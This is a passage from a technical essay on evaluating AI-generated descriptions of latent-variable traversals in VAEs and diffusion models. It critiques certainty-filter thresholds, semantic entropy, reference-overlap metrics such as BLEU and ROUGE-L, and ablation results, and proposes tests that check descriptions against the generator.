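| Average of recall and rejection rate | 0.969 | 0.690 | 0.500 |
| Jaccard index | 0.939 | 0.923 | 0.907 |

The filters' reported F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) are 0.9684 and 0.9600, only slightly higher than the score of about 0.951 from accepting everything. The average of the true positive and true negative rates is more informative because accepting everything scores only 0.5 on it.

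The large gap between the two AUCs comes from just three uninterpretable traversals that the lexical filter accepted. Five uninterpretable traversals are also too few to show how reliable the cosine filter is. A filter that rejects 55% of such traversals on average would still reject all five about 5% of the time ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$), even if nobody had tuned its threshold on them.

The cosine filter rejected eight traversals, but people could see a clear pattern in three of them, so "no clear explanation" was the wrong answer for those three. Some of these decisions may have been very close. In the 3DShapes example, the first latent variable scored 0.7419 and missed the threshold by 0.0015. It could easily have passed with another random set of answers.

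### Why the Jaccard index favours a low threshold

The Jaccard index in *LatentExplainer* compares the set of traversals that the filter accepts with the set that people find interpretable. It divides the size of their overlap by the size of their union:

$$J = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of interpretable traversals accepted, $FP$ the number of uninterpretable ones accepted, and $FN$ the number of interpretable ones rejected. Correct rejections don't appear in the formula, so they help only by keeping $FP$ small.

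If the filter accepts everything, the Jaccard index $J$ equals the share of traversals that are interpretable. With 90 interpretable traversals out of 100, that gives $J = 90/100 = 0.90$. A stricter filter that rejects all ten uninterpretable traversals, and eleven interpretable ones by mistake, scores lower, with $J = 79/90 \approx 0.88$. Averaging the share of interpretable traversals accepted and the share of uninterpretable ones rejected would instead give the strict filter 0.94 and accepting everything 0.50.

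When only half of the traversals are interpretable, accepting everything gives $J = 0.5$ and the problem mostly disappears. F1 has the same bias as the Jaccard index because $F_1 = 2J/(1+J)$, so both are highest at the same threshold. This bias toward accepting may partly explain why the threshold in *LatentExplainer* is as low as 0.2617.

It is better to choose by deciding which error is worse. Someone who labels the sliders of an image editor may not mind a few meaningless names, since users will notice when a slider does nothing useful. Someone who uses the descriptions as evidence about what a medical image generator has learned should accept more refusals to get fewer unfounded claims.

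### No test on new traversals

Neither paper describes testing its threshold on data that wasn't used to set it. The workshop study had only 49 interpretable and five uninterpretable traversals, and it used all of them both to set the threshold and to calculate precision and recall. Overfitting is probably modest because the threshold is a single number, but five uninterpretable cases are very few to fit it to.

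In *LatentExplainer*, Zhu and colleagues solve for one threshold across all their datasets and argue that this makes it less dependent on any single one. That is a good reason to pool the data, but pooling all of it leaves no dataset for testing the threshold. They could instead have set the threshold on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. Leaving out one VAE at a time would work poorly in the workshop study, because only five traversals across its nine VAEs were uninterpretable, so at least four VAEs had none on which to test a rejection.

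A threshold may also stop working when the sampling setup changes. *VLM-UQBench* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty in models that read images and text, tested how well sampling-based scores separate ambiguous or otherwise difficult questions from clean ones. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, changing the generation pipeline shifted the AUC by as much as 0.17, and the pipeline affected the AUC more than the random draw did. It is therefore safer to set the threshold again after any change to the multimodal model, its sampling settings or the prompt.

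### Semantic entropy

Similarity scores can reflect wording more than meaning. "The hair becomes lighter from left to right" and "The hair becomes darker from left to right" share seven of their eight words in order, so their ROUGE-L score is 0.875, although they contradict each other. The first sentence and "Blonder strands appear towards the final image" could describe the same change, but they share only the word "the" and score 0.13. Cosine similarity between text embeddings works better for paraphrases, but opposites often have similar embeddings too.

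Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, sets out the calculation:

1. Sample $K$ answers to the same question.
2. Use a natural language inference model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, to compare the answers.
3. Put two answers in the same cluster if each follows from the other.
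4. Compute each cluster's share of the answers, $p_k = |C_k|/K$, and then the entropy $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$.
5. Divide by $\log K$, so that the result lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose seven of ten answers say, in different words, that the object grows, and three say that the wall changes colour. The entropy is $-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.3\ln 0.3) \approx 0.61$ nats, or 0.27 after dividing by $\ln 10$. This normalized entropy ranges from 0, when all ten answers mean the same thing, to 1, when each means something different. An even split between "lighter" and "darker" scores only 0.30, so a threshold for semantic entropy has to be fairly low to catch it.

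In the workshop study, Zhu and colleagues mention semantic entropy as an option but chose similarity because GPT-4-vision didn't provide token probabilities. The version of semantic entropy described above only counts answers and doesn't need token probabilities, so they could have used it with GPT-4-vision.

Two descriptions of a traversal can land in different clusters even though they describe the same change. For example, "The blue cylinder grows" implies "The object grows", but not the other way round. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), a paper on false statements in larger language models, uses a variant that could help. It checks whether each of 25 sampled answers supports a given claim, contradicts it or does neither, then computes the entropy over these three groups. If the claim is "The object grows", the answer about the blue cylinder counts as support. The groups should still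 be inspected, because the entropy is also zero if all 25 answers contradict the claim.

Fixing the reading direction in the prompt would also help with traversals, because "lighter from left to right" and "darker from right to left" describe the same row, but a general-purpose inference model may not treat them as equivalent.

### When the answers agree on something false

Whichever score it uses, the filter can only detect disagreement among the sampled descriptions, not whether they are correct. The human labels behind both thresholds don't measure correctness either, because they record only whether people saw a clear pattern. A filter could therefore match every label and still let false descriptions through. In the workshop study's 3DShapes example, the answer that mistook the wall's orientation for a background colour passed the threshold.

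Repeated sampling corrects errors that are independent. If each of five answers had an independent 30% chance of being wrong, a majority would be wrong only 16% of the time. But all five answers come from the same network looking at the same images. If the network can't detect that the wall has turned, all five answers are likely to omit it, and sampling fifty answers would not help.

Semantic entropy has this weakness too. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2024 that it detects confabulations, a subset of false statements. Confabulations are arbitrary errors that tend to change from one sample to the next, so semantic entropy doesn't cover errors that stay the same.

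*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) measured the difference in language models answering questions in text. Existing methods separated inconsistent errors from correct answers with AUCs of up to about 90%. On errors that the model repeated consistently, semantic entropy, the best method that needs no training, did no better than random guessing and sometimes worse. Classifiers trained on the model's internal activations did better on these errors, though they also lost much of their accuracy. They can't be used on closed models such as GPT-4o, whose activations outside researchers can't access.

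Agreement among a model's answers is still some evidence that they are correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared how much a text model's answers agreed with whether the majority answer was correct, in twelve settings that varied the model and the benchmark. The correlation was positive in all twelve but never exceeded 0.6, and for a small "nano" model on difficult science questions it was only 0.21. Accepting every answer with high agreement would therefore still mean accepting many wrong ones.

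*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) points out that agreement scores for multimodal models depend only on the sampled answers. Replacing a question's images after the answers have been collected does not change the score. With traversals, if a file mix-up attached the descriptions of $z_3$ to the images of $z_5$, neither variable's certainty score would change.

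The paper also shows that agreement can be a coarse measure. With six sampled answers, the majority's share can take at most six values, and agreement can't rank right answers above wrong ones among questions with the same share. The paper's alternative uses a separate embedding network to compare the candidate answers with the question's images, sound or video. On visual questions, this improved AUC over agreement only slightly, by 0.53% and 1.19% in relative terms in the two comparisons reported.

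These results come from questions with a correct answer, mostly in text, so the figures may not apply to traversals. The problem probably does, because multimodal models are known to have trouble with position and orientation. Suppose a model describes 70 of 100 traversals correctly and consistently, gives varying wrong answers for 15, and repeats one wrong answer for each of the other 15. Filtering out all the traversals with varying answers raises the share of correct descriptions from 70% to 82% (70 of 85). The 15 remaining errors may have certainty scores as high as those of the correct descriptions. If so, a stricter threshold would remove correct descriptions along with the errors.

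This kind of partial improvement is consistent with *LatentExplainer*'s ablation, in which removing the filter made the descriptions worse. To learn how often accepted descriptions are wrong, a researcher has to label their accuracy on traversals that weren't used to set the threshold. Even if every labeled description is correct, it takes 29 of them to say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%, since $0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$.

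## Scoring descriptions against human wording

A multimodal model's answers can agree with each other and still be wrong, so Zhu and colleagues also compare the final description with sentences that people wrote about the same traversal. Their automatic scores measure how similar the two texts are, so a description can score low because it is false or because it is true but worded differently.

### The reference descriptions

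The 2024 workshop study has four reference descriptions per traversal, or 24 for each of the nine VAEs. Several wordings help because, in the usual versions of these scores, a description can earn credit by matching any one of the references.

For *LatentExplainer*, three annotators wrote the references from the same prompts that Zhu and colleagues gave the multimodal models. An annotator describing a β-TCVAE traversal would therefore have read that both rows show the same pattern of change, and could have answered "No clear explanation". Because the two studies collected their references differently, their scores are not directly comparable.

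### What each score compares

Both studies use BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore. The workshop study also uses METEOR, and *LatentExplainer* also uses SPICE and BARTScore.

| Score | What it compares |
|---|---|
| BLEU | Runs of one to four words in the description that also occur in a reference |
| ROUGE-L | The longest series of words that both sentences contain in the same order, with gaps allowed |
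| METEOR | Single words, with shared stems and synonyms also counting as matches |
| SPICE | The objects, attributes and relations that a parser extracts from each sentence |
| BERTScore | Embeddings of the words in context, each paired with the most similar word in the other sentence |
| BARTScore | The probability that BART, a text-generating network, assigns to one sentence given the other |

ROUGE-L is the easiest to work out by hand. If the longest shared series has $L$ words, the description has $m$ words and the reference has $n$, then

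$$P = \frac{L}{m}, \qquad R = \frac{L}{n}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the reference is "The wall color changes from green to red", which has eight words. The description "The wall color changes from green to blue" is false, but it shares the first seven words, so $P$ and $R$ are both 7/8 and the score is 0.875. "The background shifts gradually toward a reddish hue" is true and also has eight words, but it shares only "the", so it scores 0.125.

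BLEU makes the contrast even larger. It multiplies the shares of matching runs of one, two, three and four words, takes the fourth root, and applies a penalty for short answers:

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\; e^{1-r/c}\right)\,(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $c$ is the length of the description and $r$ the length of the reference. For the false sentence, the four shares are 7/8, 6/7, 5/6 and 4/5. Their product is 1/2, which gives a BLEU score of 0.84. The true sentence shares no pair of neighbouring words with the reference, so it scores 0. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) notes that BLEU often fails to capture the similar meaning of valid paraphrases.

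The other scores handle paraphrases better. METEOR can match "colour" with a synonym such as "hue", but it would still count seven identical words in the false sentence as matches. BERTScore can score "red" and "reddish" as similar, but it may do the same for "red" and "blue", because both are colours and occur in the same kinds of sentence.

SPICE comes from research on captions for single images, which rarely describe a change. "The ball changes from green to red" and "The ball changes from red to green" mention the same ball and the same two colours, so SPICE may give them nearly the same score. BARTScore depends on word order, but its values are hard to interpret because they are average log-probabilities. They are negative, and values closer to zero are better. For example, an average of −2 per word piece corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.

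### The 2024 scores

In the workshop study, Zhu and colleagues scored four multimodal models on each of the nine VAEs. They conclude that GPT-4-vision did best overall, but how clearly it led depends on the score used. The table below shows the number of VAEs for which it came first, and its range of scores alongside that of InstructBLIP, which often just repeated the instructions.

| Score | GPT-4-vision first, of 9 VAEs | GPT-4-vision, lowest to highest | InstructBLIP, lowest to highest |
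|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 4 | 0.000–0.061 | 0.000–0.065 |
| ROUGE-L | 4, plus a tie | 0.181–0.222 | 0.133–0.197 |
| METEOR | 9 | 0.276–0.370 | 0.107–0.249 |
| BERTScore | 6 | 0.858–0.875 | 0.836–0.849 |

InstructBLIP and GPT-4-vision have non-overlapping score ranges on both METEOR and BERTScore, although the BERTScore ranges are only 0.009 apart. BLEU does not separate the two models at all. For a standard VAE trained on dSprites, InstructBLIP has a BLEU score of 0.065 and GPT-4-vision has 0.051. A description that repeats the instruction can contain phrases that people also use in their descriptions, and these may be enough to produce such a low score.

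LLaVA-1.5 has the highest BLEU and ROUGE-L scores in the study, 0.099 and 0.245, for a β-TCVAE trained on MNIST. GPT-4-vision scores 0.040 and 0.207 on the same images, although LLaVA described the images without naming what varied. Even on METEOR, the two models are almost level here, at 0.288 for GPT-4-vision and 0.287 for LLaVA. LLaVA probably scores well because a sentence about handwritten digits shares many words with a reference about how those digits change.

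Small samples make BLEU especially unstable. Each entry covers only six traversals. Suppose a model writes six answers of 20 words, which contain 102 runs of four words in total. If the shares of matching runs of one, two and three words are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.03, and a single run of four matches, BLEU over the whole set is

$$\left(0.4 \times 0.1 \times 0.03 \times \tfrac{1}{102}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.059$$

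Without that one match, the score is 0, so one phrase can account for most of the differences in the BLEU column unless the software smooths such zeros. A score of 0.000, which occurs ten times in the study, does not mean all six answers were wrong.

### Results with GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude

*LatentExplainer* multiplies most of its scores by 100, so a BLEU of 0.25 appears as 25. Zhu and colleagues compare each multimodal model on its own with the same model inside their framework, which adds the inductive bias prompt and the certainty filter. They highlight these results:

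| Generator and dataset | Multimodal model | BLEU | Other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE, 3DShapes | GPT-4o | 5.51 → 25.40 | SPICE 7.92 → 22.78 |
| β-TCVAE, dSprites | GPT-4o | 0.00 → 12.55 | ROUGE-L 16.19 → 37.30 |
| Stable Diffusion, CelebA-HQ | GPT-4o | 5.79 → 18.50 | ROUGE-L 23.89 → 40.85, SPICE 12.68 → 23.90 |
| DDPM, AFHQ | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.16 → 12.52 | ROUGE-L 22.25 → 31.68, SPICE 13.34 → 20.05 |

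The framework helps on both synthetic images and photographs. The gains are generally smaller with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro than with GPT-4o, and the paper describes Gemini as a weaker baseline. All three models date from 2024, and there seems to be no published rerun with newer ones. Newer models recognise colour and size changes much better, so they might benefit less from the framework, or they might make better use of it.

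BLEU grows by a larger factor than the other scores. For Stable Diffusion on CelebA-HQ, it more than triples, while SPICE rises by a factor of 1.9 and ROUGE-L by 1.7. This is partly because BLEU's formula keeps the score near zero until longer phrases match, so a moderate shift toward the references' wording can multiply it several times.

It is also hard to say how good a BLEU of 25.40 is. Scoring each annotator's sentences against those of the other annotators would help show this. If people reach only 30 against each other, GPT-4o is already close to the practical limit, but if they reach 60, it has a lot of room to improve.

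### Removing one part at a time

To test which parts of the framework matter, Zhu and colleagues removed the inductive bias prompt, the certainty filter, or both, using GPT-4o throughout. An earlier version of the paper gives averages over the datasets. It also reports accuracy as judged by human annotators, presumably the share of descriptions they considered correct. Each cell below gives BLEU, then accuracy.

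| Generator and assumption | Full method | No bias prompt | No filter | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, disentanglement | 25.1, 76.3% | 4.0, 32.4% | 16.8, 70.0% | 2.9, 32.2% |
| β-TCVAE, disentanglement | 22.6, 82.4% | 3.8, 52.9% | 18.7, 54.9% | 3.5, 47.1% |
| CSVAE, combination | 25.8, 81.0% | 8.7, 54.6% | 16.2, 66.7% | 5.8, 52.4% |
| Stable Diffusion, conditional | 16.7, 89.3% | 8.9, 63.1% | 14.9, 88.4% | 7.1, 55.6% |
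| CSVAE, conditional | 23.7, 75.6% | 11.0, 48.9% | 11.8, 57.8% | 6.5, 44.4% |

In every row, removing the prompt lowers both numbers more than removing the filter does. The published version accordingly calls the inductive bias the "most important and necessary component" and the filter less critical.

For β-TCVAE, however, BLEU understates the filter's usefulness. Removing the prompt lowers BLEU by 18.8 points, while removing the filter lowers it by only 3.9. The drops in accuracy are nearly equal, at 29.5 and 27.5 percentage points. The accuracy figures are consistent with 42 correct answers out of 51 for the full method, 27 without the prompt and 28 without the filter, so the last two may differ by a single judgement.

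The filter also seems to work better when GPT-4o has the prompt. For β-TCVAE, it raises accuracy by 27.5 points with the prompt but by only 5.8 without it, and in four of the five rows the gain is larger with the prompt. This makes sense because the filter picks the most typical of several answers, which is usually right when most of them are right but doesn't help much when most are vague or wrong.

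Stable Diffusion is the exception, because when GPT-4o is given the prompt, the filter raises its score only from 88.4% to 89.3%. This prompt names the property to look for, so repeated answers may differ little.

One of two further exceptions in the published results by dataset is β-TCVAE on dSprites, where BLEU is higher without the filter (17.16) than with the full method (12.55). The filter may have replaced a usable description with "No clear explanation", which would remove all its matching phrases. But the threshold of 0.2617 is so low that few descriptions would fail it, so the filter more probably selected a typical answer whose wording was further from the references. A VAE has few traversals, so either effect could move BLEU by several points.

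The other exception is CSVAE under conditional bias on 3DShapes, where dropping the bias prompt lowers the score less than dropping the filter does. Results in the earlier version of the paper also suggest that the prompt helped little there. Annotators judged 80.0% of the descriptions accurate without it and 73.3% with it, which would fit 12 and 11 correct answers out of 15. A one-answer difference is too small to show that the prompt did harm, but these results don't show the large gain seen elsewhere.

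The earlier version's BLEU scores for CSVAE without the prompt are inconsistent. Its table of results by dataset gives 6.1 on CelebA-HQ, 5.4 on 3DShapes and 0.0 on dSprites, which average 3.8, but the ablation table gives 11.0. The accuracy averages in the two tables agree. If the 3DShapes entry is the wrong one, its correct value would be $3 \times 11.0 - 6.1 - 0.0 = 26.9$, slightly above the full method's 25.7, so the prompt would not have improved BLEU on this dataset either.

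### Similar words from the same prompt

A prompted model has an advantage if the people who wrote the references read the same prompt. Suppose the prompt for a Stable Diffusion traversal names "young appearance", and an annotator writes "The person becomes progressively younger". GPT-4o, given the same prompt, answers "The person gradually becomes younger" and gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.8. Without the prompt, it might answer "The wrinkles fade and the skin gets smoother". This could be just as accurate, and arguably more useful, but it scores only 0.15.

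The annotators may be right that the person looks younger, and "younger" may be a good summary. Even so, the score combines two effects of the prompt: a better understanding of the images and wording closer to the reference.

Stock openings such as "The pattern of change" can raise these scores, just as they raise the certainty score. If the annotators used them too, descriptions of unrelated changes would overlap. "The pattern of change is that the object grows" and "The pattern of change is that the wall darkens" share seven of their nine words, which gives them a ROUGE-L score of 0.78 and a BLEU score of 0.73.

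The closing question, "What is the pattern of change?", is the same with and without the bias prompt, so this opening alone shouldn't favour the full method. It does favour models that repeat the question's wording over models that answer directly.

### The effect of "No clear explanation"

If an annotator sees no pattern and writes "No clear explanation", a multimodal model that gives exactly the same answer gets a ROUGE-L score of 1. A correct description of a real change rarely scores that high, because it can be worded in many ways.

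A few refusals can therefore change an average noticeably. Suppose two systems are tested on 20 traversals, two of which have no visible pattern, and both average 0.35 on the other 18. One system refuses to describe the two empty traversals and scores 1 on each, for an overall average of 0.415. The other invents a pattern for both and scores 0.05 on each, for an average of 0.32. The first system is better at handling empty traversals, but it scores no higher on visible changes. Its lead is 9.5 points on the 100-point scale, more than half of the ROUGE-L gain for Stable Diffusion on CelebA-HQ.

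When the reference does describe a change, a refusal scores very poorly, and in BLEU it also triggers the penalty for short answers. Suppose the references average 15 words, and half of a system's answers are 15-word descriptions while the other half are three-word refusals. Answers then average nine words, and if BLEU is computed over the whole set at once, the penalty is $e^{1-15/9} \approx 0.51$. This penalty alone roughly halves the system's BLEU, and the refusals lower it further by failing to match phrases in the references.

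In *LatentExplainer*, GPT-4o tends to refuse more often without the bias prompt, so some of the low baseline scores could reflect caution about an unclear question rather than false descriptions. It would be better to report the share of correct decisions about whether to answer separately from the quality of the descriptions on traversals where both the system and the annotators gave one.

### Did the baselines see the same images?

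The framework changes both the prompt and the images, because it adds rows made after shifting other latent variables. A fair test of the prompt must use the same rows in both conditions.

In Zhu and colleagues' published DDPM examples, one answer GPT-4o gave without the bias prompt still describes facial features that become "more symmetrical and polished" in "both rows of images".

If the baselines in the result tables also received the full grid, the difference between the conditions comes from the prompt and the filter, as intended. But the baseline is then weaker than the simplest alternative to the framework, which is to show GPT-4o a single row and ask what changes. In the baseline, GPT-4o would instead have received two or three rows with no explanation of how they were related, and a question about "the pattern of change" in the singular.

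A single-row baseline would show how much the whole framework adds to the simple procedure. Another useful baseline would include all the rows and a neutral explanation of their layout, for example that each row varies the same latent variable from a different starting point. Comparing that with the bias prompt would show whether stating the generator's assumptions helps, or whether explaining the layout is enough.

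### What the gains support

The gains probably reflect more than wording. In the earlier version's averages, the bias prompt raised human-judged accuracy by 26 to 44 percentage points in all five settings, and a human judge can accept a paraphrase. This is the best evidence in either study that the prompt made GPT-4o's descriptions more accurate. The evidence comes from grids of several rows and a model from 2024.

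The accuracy figures would be more convincing if the judges had not known which answers came from the full method and had not read the bias prompt. A judge who has just read that the property of interest is a young appearance may accept "younger" as correct more readily. Having the judges assess the images before reading the model's description would reduce this risk.

BLEU is also a poor guide to correctness when the generators differ. With the full method, Stable Diffusion has the lowest BLEU in the ablation table (16.7) but the highest accuracy (89.3%), while β-TCVAE without the filter has a BLEU of 18.7 and an accuracy of only 54.9%. BLEU is more useful for comparing two systems on the same images and references, although the LLaVA result shows that it can rank even those wrongly. Even with the full method, 11% to 24% of the descriptions were apparently inaccurate, so a high score for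 the method doesn't make any particular description reliable.

To test whether the bias prompt improves the descriptions or only brings their wording closer to the references, one group of annotators could write references after reading the prompt, and another after reading only a neutral account of the rows. If the prompted system leads by 15 points against the first set and 14 against the second, shared wording explains very little of the gain. If it leads by only two points against the second set, most of the gain came from the prompt's vocabulary.

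A language model can also score descriptions in place of word overlap. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), which studies descriptions of features inside a language model, uses a language model judge to rate how similar a description is to a reference, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The judge's agreement with people is 81.25%. For traversals, the instructions could require a description to give the right factor and direction of change. The judge should then reject the wall that turns blue and give at least partial credit to the background that turns reddish.

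Such a judge would still make errors, and random errors make good and bad systems look more alike. Suppose a judge labels each description "correct" or "incorrect" and is right 81.25% of the time, whichever label is true. If one system is really correct on 80% of traversals and another on 50%, the judge would report about 69% and 50%, which preserves their order but shrinks the gap from 30 points to 19.

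A text-only judge's scores also depend on the reference being true. If the annotator and GPT-4o both wrote "younger" because the prompt suggested it, but the images show only a change in lighting, the judge would give the description full marks.

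## Testing a description against the generator

Anyone with the generator can check a description of a latent variable against new images, without a reference sentence. For example, if raising the third variable of a VAE is described as making the object grow, the object should also grow from base codes that the multimodal model never saw. Zhu and colleagues could have tested this in *LatentExplainer*, because two of their datasets have known factors, but the published scores only compare descriptions with human-written sentences.

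### Measuring which factor moves

On dSprites and 3DShapes, the most direct test is to measure the factors in the decoded images.

1. Train a small network on the original images to predict their factors. Rotation and colour wrap around, so it should predict them as angles.
2. Encode and decode held-out images with known factors, and check that the network's predictions survive the blur that a VAE adds.
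3. Traverse the latent variable from ten new base codes and predict the factors of every decoded image.
4. For each factor $f$, average the change along the rows as a share of the factor's full range.
5. Ask someone who hasn't seen the images to translate the description into factors from a fixed list, each with a direction. Compare the two.

If $\hat f_{b,k}$ is the predicted value for image $k$ from base code $b$, step 4 computes

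$$C_f = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{\max_k \hat f_{b,k}-\min_k \hat f_{b,k}}{\text{range of } f}$$

Shape has no numeric range, so we measure the share of rows in which the predicted shape changes. We unwrap angles first, because otherwise a full turn could look like no turn.

If scale rises by 62% of its range and no other factor changes by more than 5%, "The shape grows" passes. "The shape moves right" fails, and so does "The shape shrinks", which names the right factor but the wrong direction. The threshold for ignoring small changes can be set by running the network on rows of original images in which only one factor varies. Any change in its estimates of the other factors is measurement error.

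Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, matched latent variables to true factors differently, by computing how much information each variable carries about each factor. Their dSprites VAE scored 0.09 on the mutual information gap and 0.40 on DCI, a measure of how far each variable helps to predict only one factor. A perfectly disentangled model scores 1 on both. One participant noticed that two of the VAE's variables were "moving the object in the diagonal way", so the description "moves right" would be only half correct for either.

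Measuring the decoded images tests a traversal description more directly than information scores like these do, because the description is about how a variable affects the decoder's output, while the scores measure what the encoder puts into the variable.

### Matching descriptions to unseen traversals

The second test needs no list of factors. Suppose a VAE has six latent variables, each with a fixed description. The tester draws a new base code, generates one traversal per variable, and shows the six traversals as rows of images to a judge who has seen none of the earlier images. The judge is given one description and asked which row it fits. Testing all six descriptions on each of ten base codes, with the rows in a new order each time, gives 60 trials.

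A judge who guesses gets $60/6 = 10$ right on average, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{60 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \times \tfrac{5}{6}} \approx 2.89$$

A score of 24 is about 4.8 standard deviations above that. If the trials were independent guesses, it would occur less than once in 50,000 attempts.

But 24 out of 60 is only 40%, and the total doesn't show which descriptions work. Two perfect descriptions and four useless ones would score about 27, because the useless ones would get six or seven right between them by luck. Counting each description's correct answers separately is better. The probability of getting at least six out of ten by guessing is about 0.24%, which is low enough to be significant even when testing six descriptions at once.

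A judge may also favour one striking row. A judge who picks the same row for every description gets 10 out of 60 overall, but 10 out of 10 for the description that belongs to that row. The results should therefore include how often the judge chose each row for the five descriptions that don't belong to it.

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) ran a two-choice version of this test on sparse autoencoder features from two image encoders. They chose 1,000 features and, for each, five pairs of held-out images that looked similar overall but activated the feature very differently. GPT-5.6-Terra used a description of the feature to predict which image activated it more. Across four datasets, it was right 59.0% to 74.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With 5,000 pairs, even the 59% result is very unlikely to be due to chance, though about four in ten of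 those predictions were wrong.

The same model had written the descriptions from the images that activated each feature most. When Gu and colleagues gave it those images instead of its description, accuracy rose by 0.6 to 5.9 percentage points in all eight combinations of dataset and encoder, so the descriptions apparently left out some of the pattern.

This suggests repeating the matching test with an example traversal in place of each description. If the judge gets 55 right with examples and 24 with descriptions, the descriptions are the problem. If both scores are 24, the judge may be unable to see the changes.

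Asking the judge to choose a row is also safer than asking for a score out of ten. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into correct answers about images and tested whether four multimodal models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, detected them. When the models scored one answer at a time, 24.6% to 47.6% of the errors left the score unchanged, depending on the model and prompt. When the models compared the correct and altered answers side by side, they failed to prefer the correct one in 11.6% to 22.8% of cases.

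Comparisons push a judge to pick a winner even when the answers are equally good. The same models called two such answers equal in no more than 22.5% of cases. The matching test should therefore offer "none of these" as an option, and some trials should leave out the correct row to see whether the judge chooses that option.

The layout of example images can mislead people. Ross and colleagues showed participants rows of examples and asked whether a hidden variable was low, medium or high in a given picture. Participants did almost perfectly on the vertical position of dSprites shapes but struggled with horizontal position, where the shape moved in the same direction as the row. Stacking the images vertically, or showing them as a short animation, should help with sideways movement.

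The task also failed at its main purpose. On a dataset of curves, participants who saw grouped examples answered 81% of questions correctly for an entangled autoencoder but only 65% for a generator built from the true factors. They matched pictures by eye without working out what the variables meant. A judge who has only a description can't do this, but the version with example traversals allows it.

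### Finding what a description leaves out

If a variable changes both size and position, the description "The shape grows" will often pass the matching test, because growth alone is enough to pick out the row. Measuring the factors can show what the description misses. For example, if scale changes by 62% of its range, horizontal position by 48%, and everything else by less than the measurement error, the description omits the change in position. We can score a description by the share of named factors that change and the share of changing factors that it names, then combine the two into an F1 score.

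| Description | Named factors that change | Changing factors named | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The shape grows and moves right" | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| "The shape grows, moves right and rotates" | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.80 |
| "The shape grows" | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 0.67 |
| "The shape rotates" | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 | 0.00 |

The choice of F1 matters. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 metrics for descriptions of single units in a network. Its example is a neuron that responds to pets. A metric based only on whether strongly activating images fit the description gives "animal" a perfect score, even though it is too broad. "Dog" is too narrow, but it gets a perfect score from a metric based only on whether images that fit the description activate the neuron.

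They turned this into two checks on the metrics. The first removes a random half of the correct concept's labels, and the second adds false labels until there are twice as many. A sound metric should give a lower score both times. Only F1, the Jaccard index, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve did so for more than 90% of units in every version of the checks. Accuracy failed both because most images neither contain the concept nor activate the unit, and these easy cases dominate the score.

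Traversals have the same imbalance. Six variables and the six factors of 3DShapes make 36 combinations, of which perhaps eight involve a real change. A system that never names a factor would be right about the other 28, for an accuracy of 78%, but its F1 would be 0.

We can check any test of traversal descriptions in a similar way, by deleting one factor from a correct description, or separately adding a false one, and seeing whether the score falls. The matching test's score often won't fall after the deletion, so the test can't replace measuring what else changes.

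Even careful people leave things out when they describe a latent variable. Ross and colleagues had five participants label the variables of a β-TCVAE trained on MNIST, and the labels for one variable included "thickness", "closedness" and "0-1". These could all be partly true of a variable that thickens a stroke while turning one digit into another.

It also helps to check that the perturbation did what the researcher intended. Gu and colleagues changed one feature, generated an image, passed the image back through the encoder, and measured the feature again. Features of the whole image moved in the intended direction in 87.0% of cases, but features of small patches did so in only 64.4%. They also compared the change in the target feature with changes in other features.

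For a VAE, the equivalent test is to encode the images from a traversal and look at the means. The mean of the traversed variable should rise steadily while the others stay roughly constant. Otherwise, the factor measurements still show how the images changed, but the sweep may have reached values that the encoder no longer recovers from the decoder's images.

*FADE* (2025) scores descriptions of language model features on four metrics and finds that relying on a single one often gives an incomplete or misleading picture. One of the four, faithfulness, tests the feature's causal effect on the model's output. A judge rates how often the output matches the description when the feature is amplified, compared with when it is removed (*Semantic Regexes*, 2025).

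### Reconstructing an image with labelled sliders

Ross and colleagues developed a test in which people operate the generator. Each participant sees a starting image, a target image and one slider per latent variable, and tries to turn the first image into the second. On dSprites, a question counted as solved when the images agreed on 90% of their active pixels, and participants could skip it after 30 seconds.

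The test separated good generators from bad ones. Fifteen people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, tried three dSprites generators. They solved 15% of the questions with an ordinary autoencoder, 51% with a VAE, and 75% with a generator built from the true factors. On MNIST, with 15 people per model, people solved 38% of the questions with an autoencoder, 62% with a β-TCVAE, and 73% with a version that also learned from digit labels.

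The MNIST figures exclude participants who solved none of the seven questions. This probably makes the hardest models look better than they are, since only 42% of participants remained for a ten-variable autoencoder, compared with 88% for the easiest model of that size.

Participants who understood a variable knew in advance which way to move its slider, while the others tended to try sliders until the agreement score rose. *From Embeddings to Exploration* (Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar exercise, the Identikit Game, in which users adjust the latent variables of a β-VAE to reach a target image.

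These experiments measured how understandable a generator is, but they didn't test written descriptions. To test them, we could give one group sliders labelled with the descriptions, a second group unlabelled sliders, and a third group the same labels attached to the wrong sliders. Correct labels should raise the completion rate and the share of first moves in the right direction. If the wrong labels help just as much, the benefit doesn't come from the labels' meaning.

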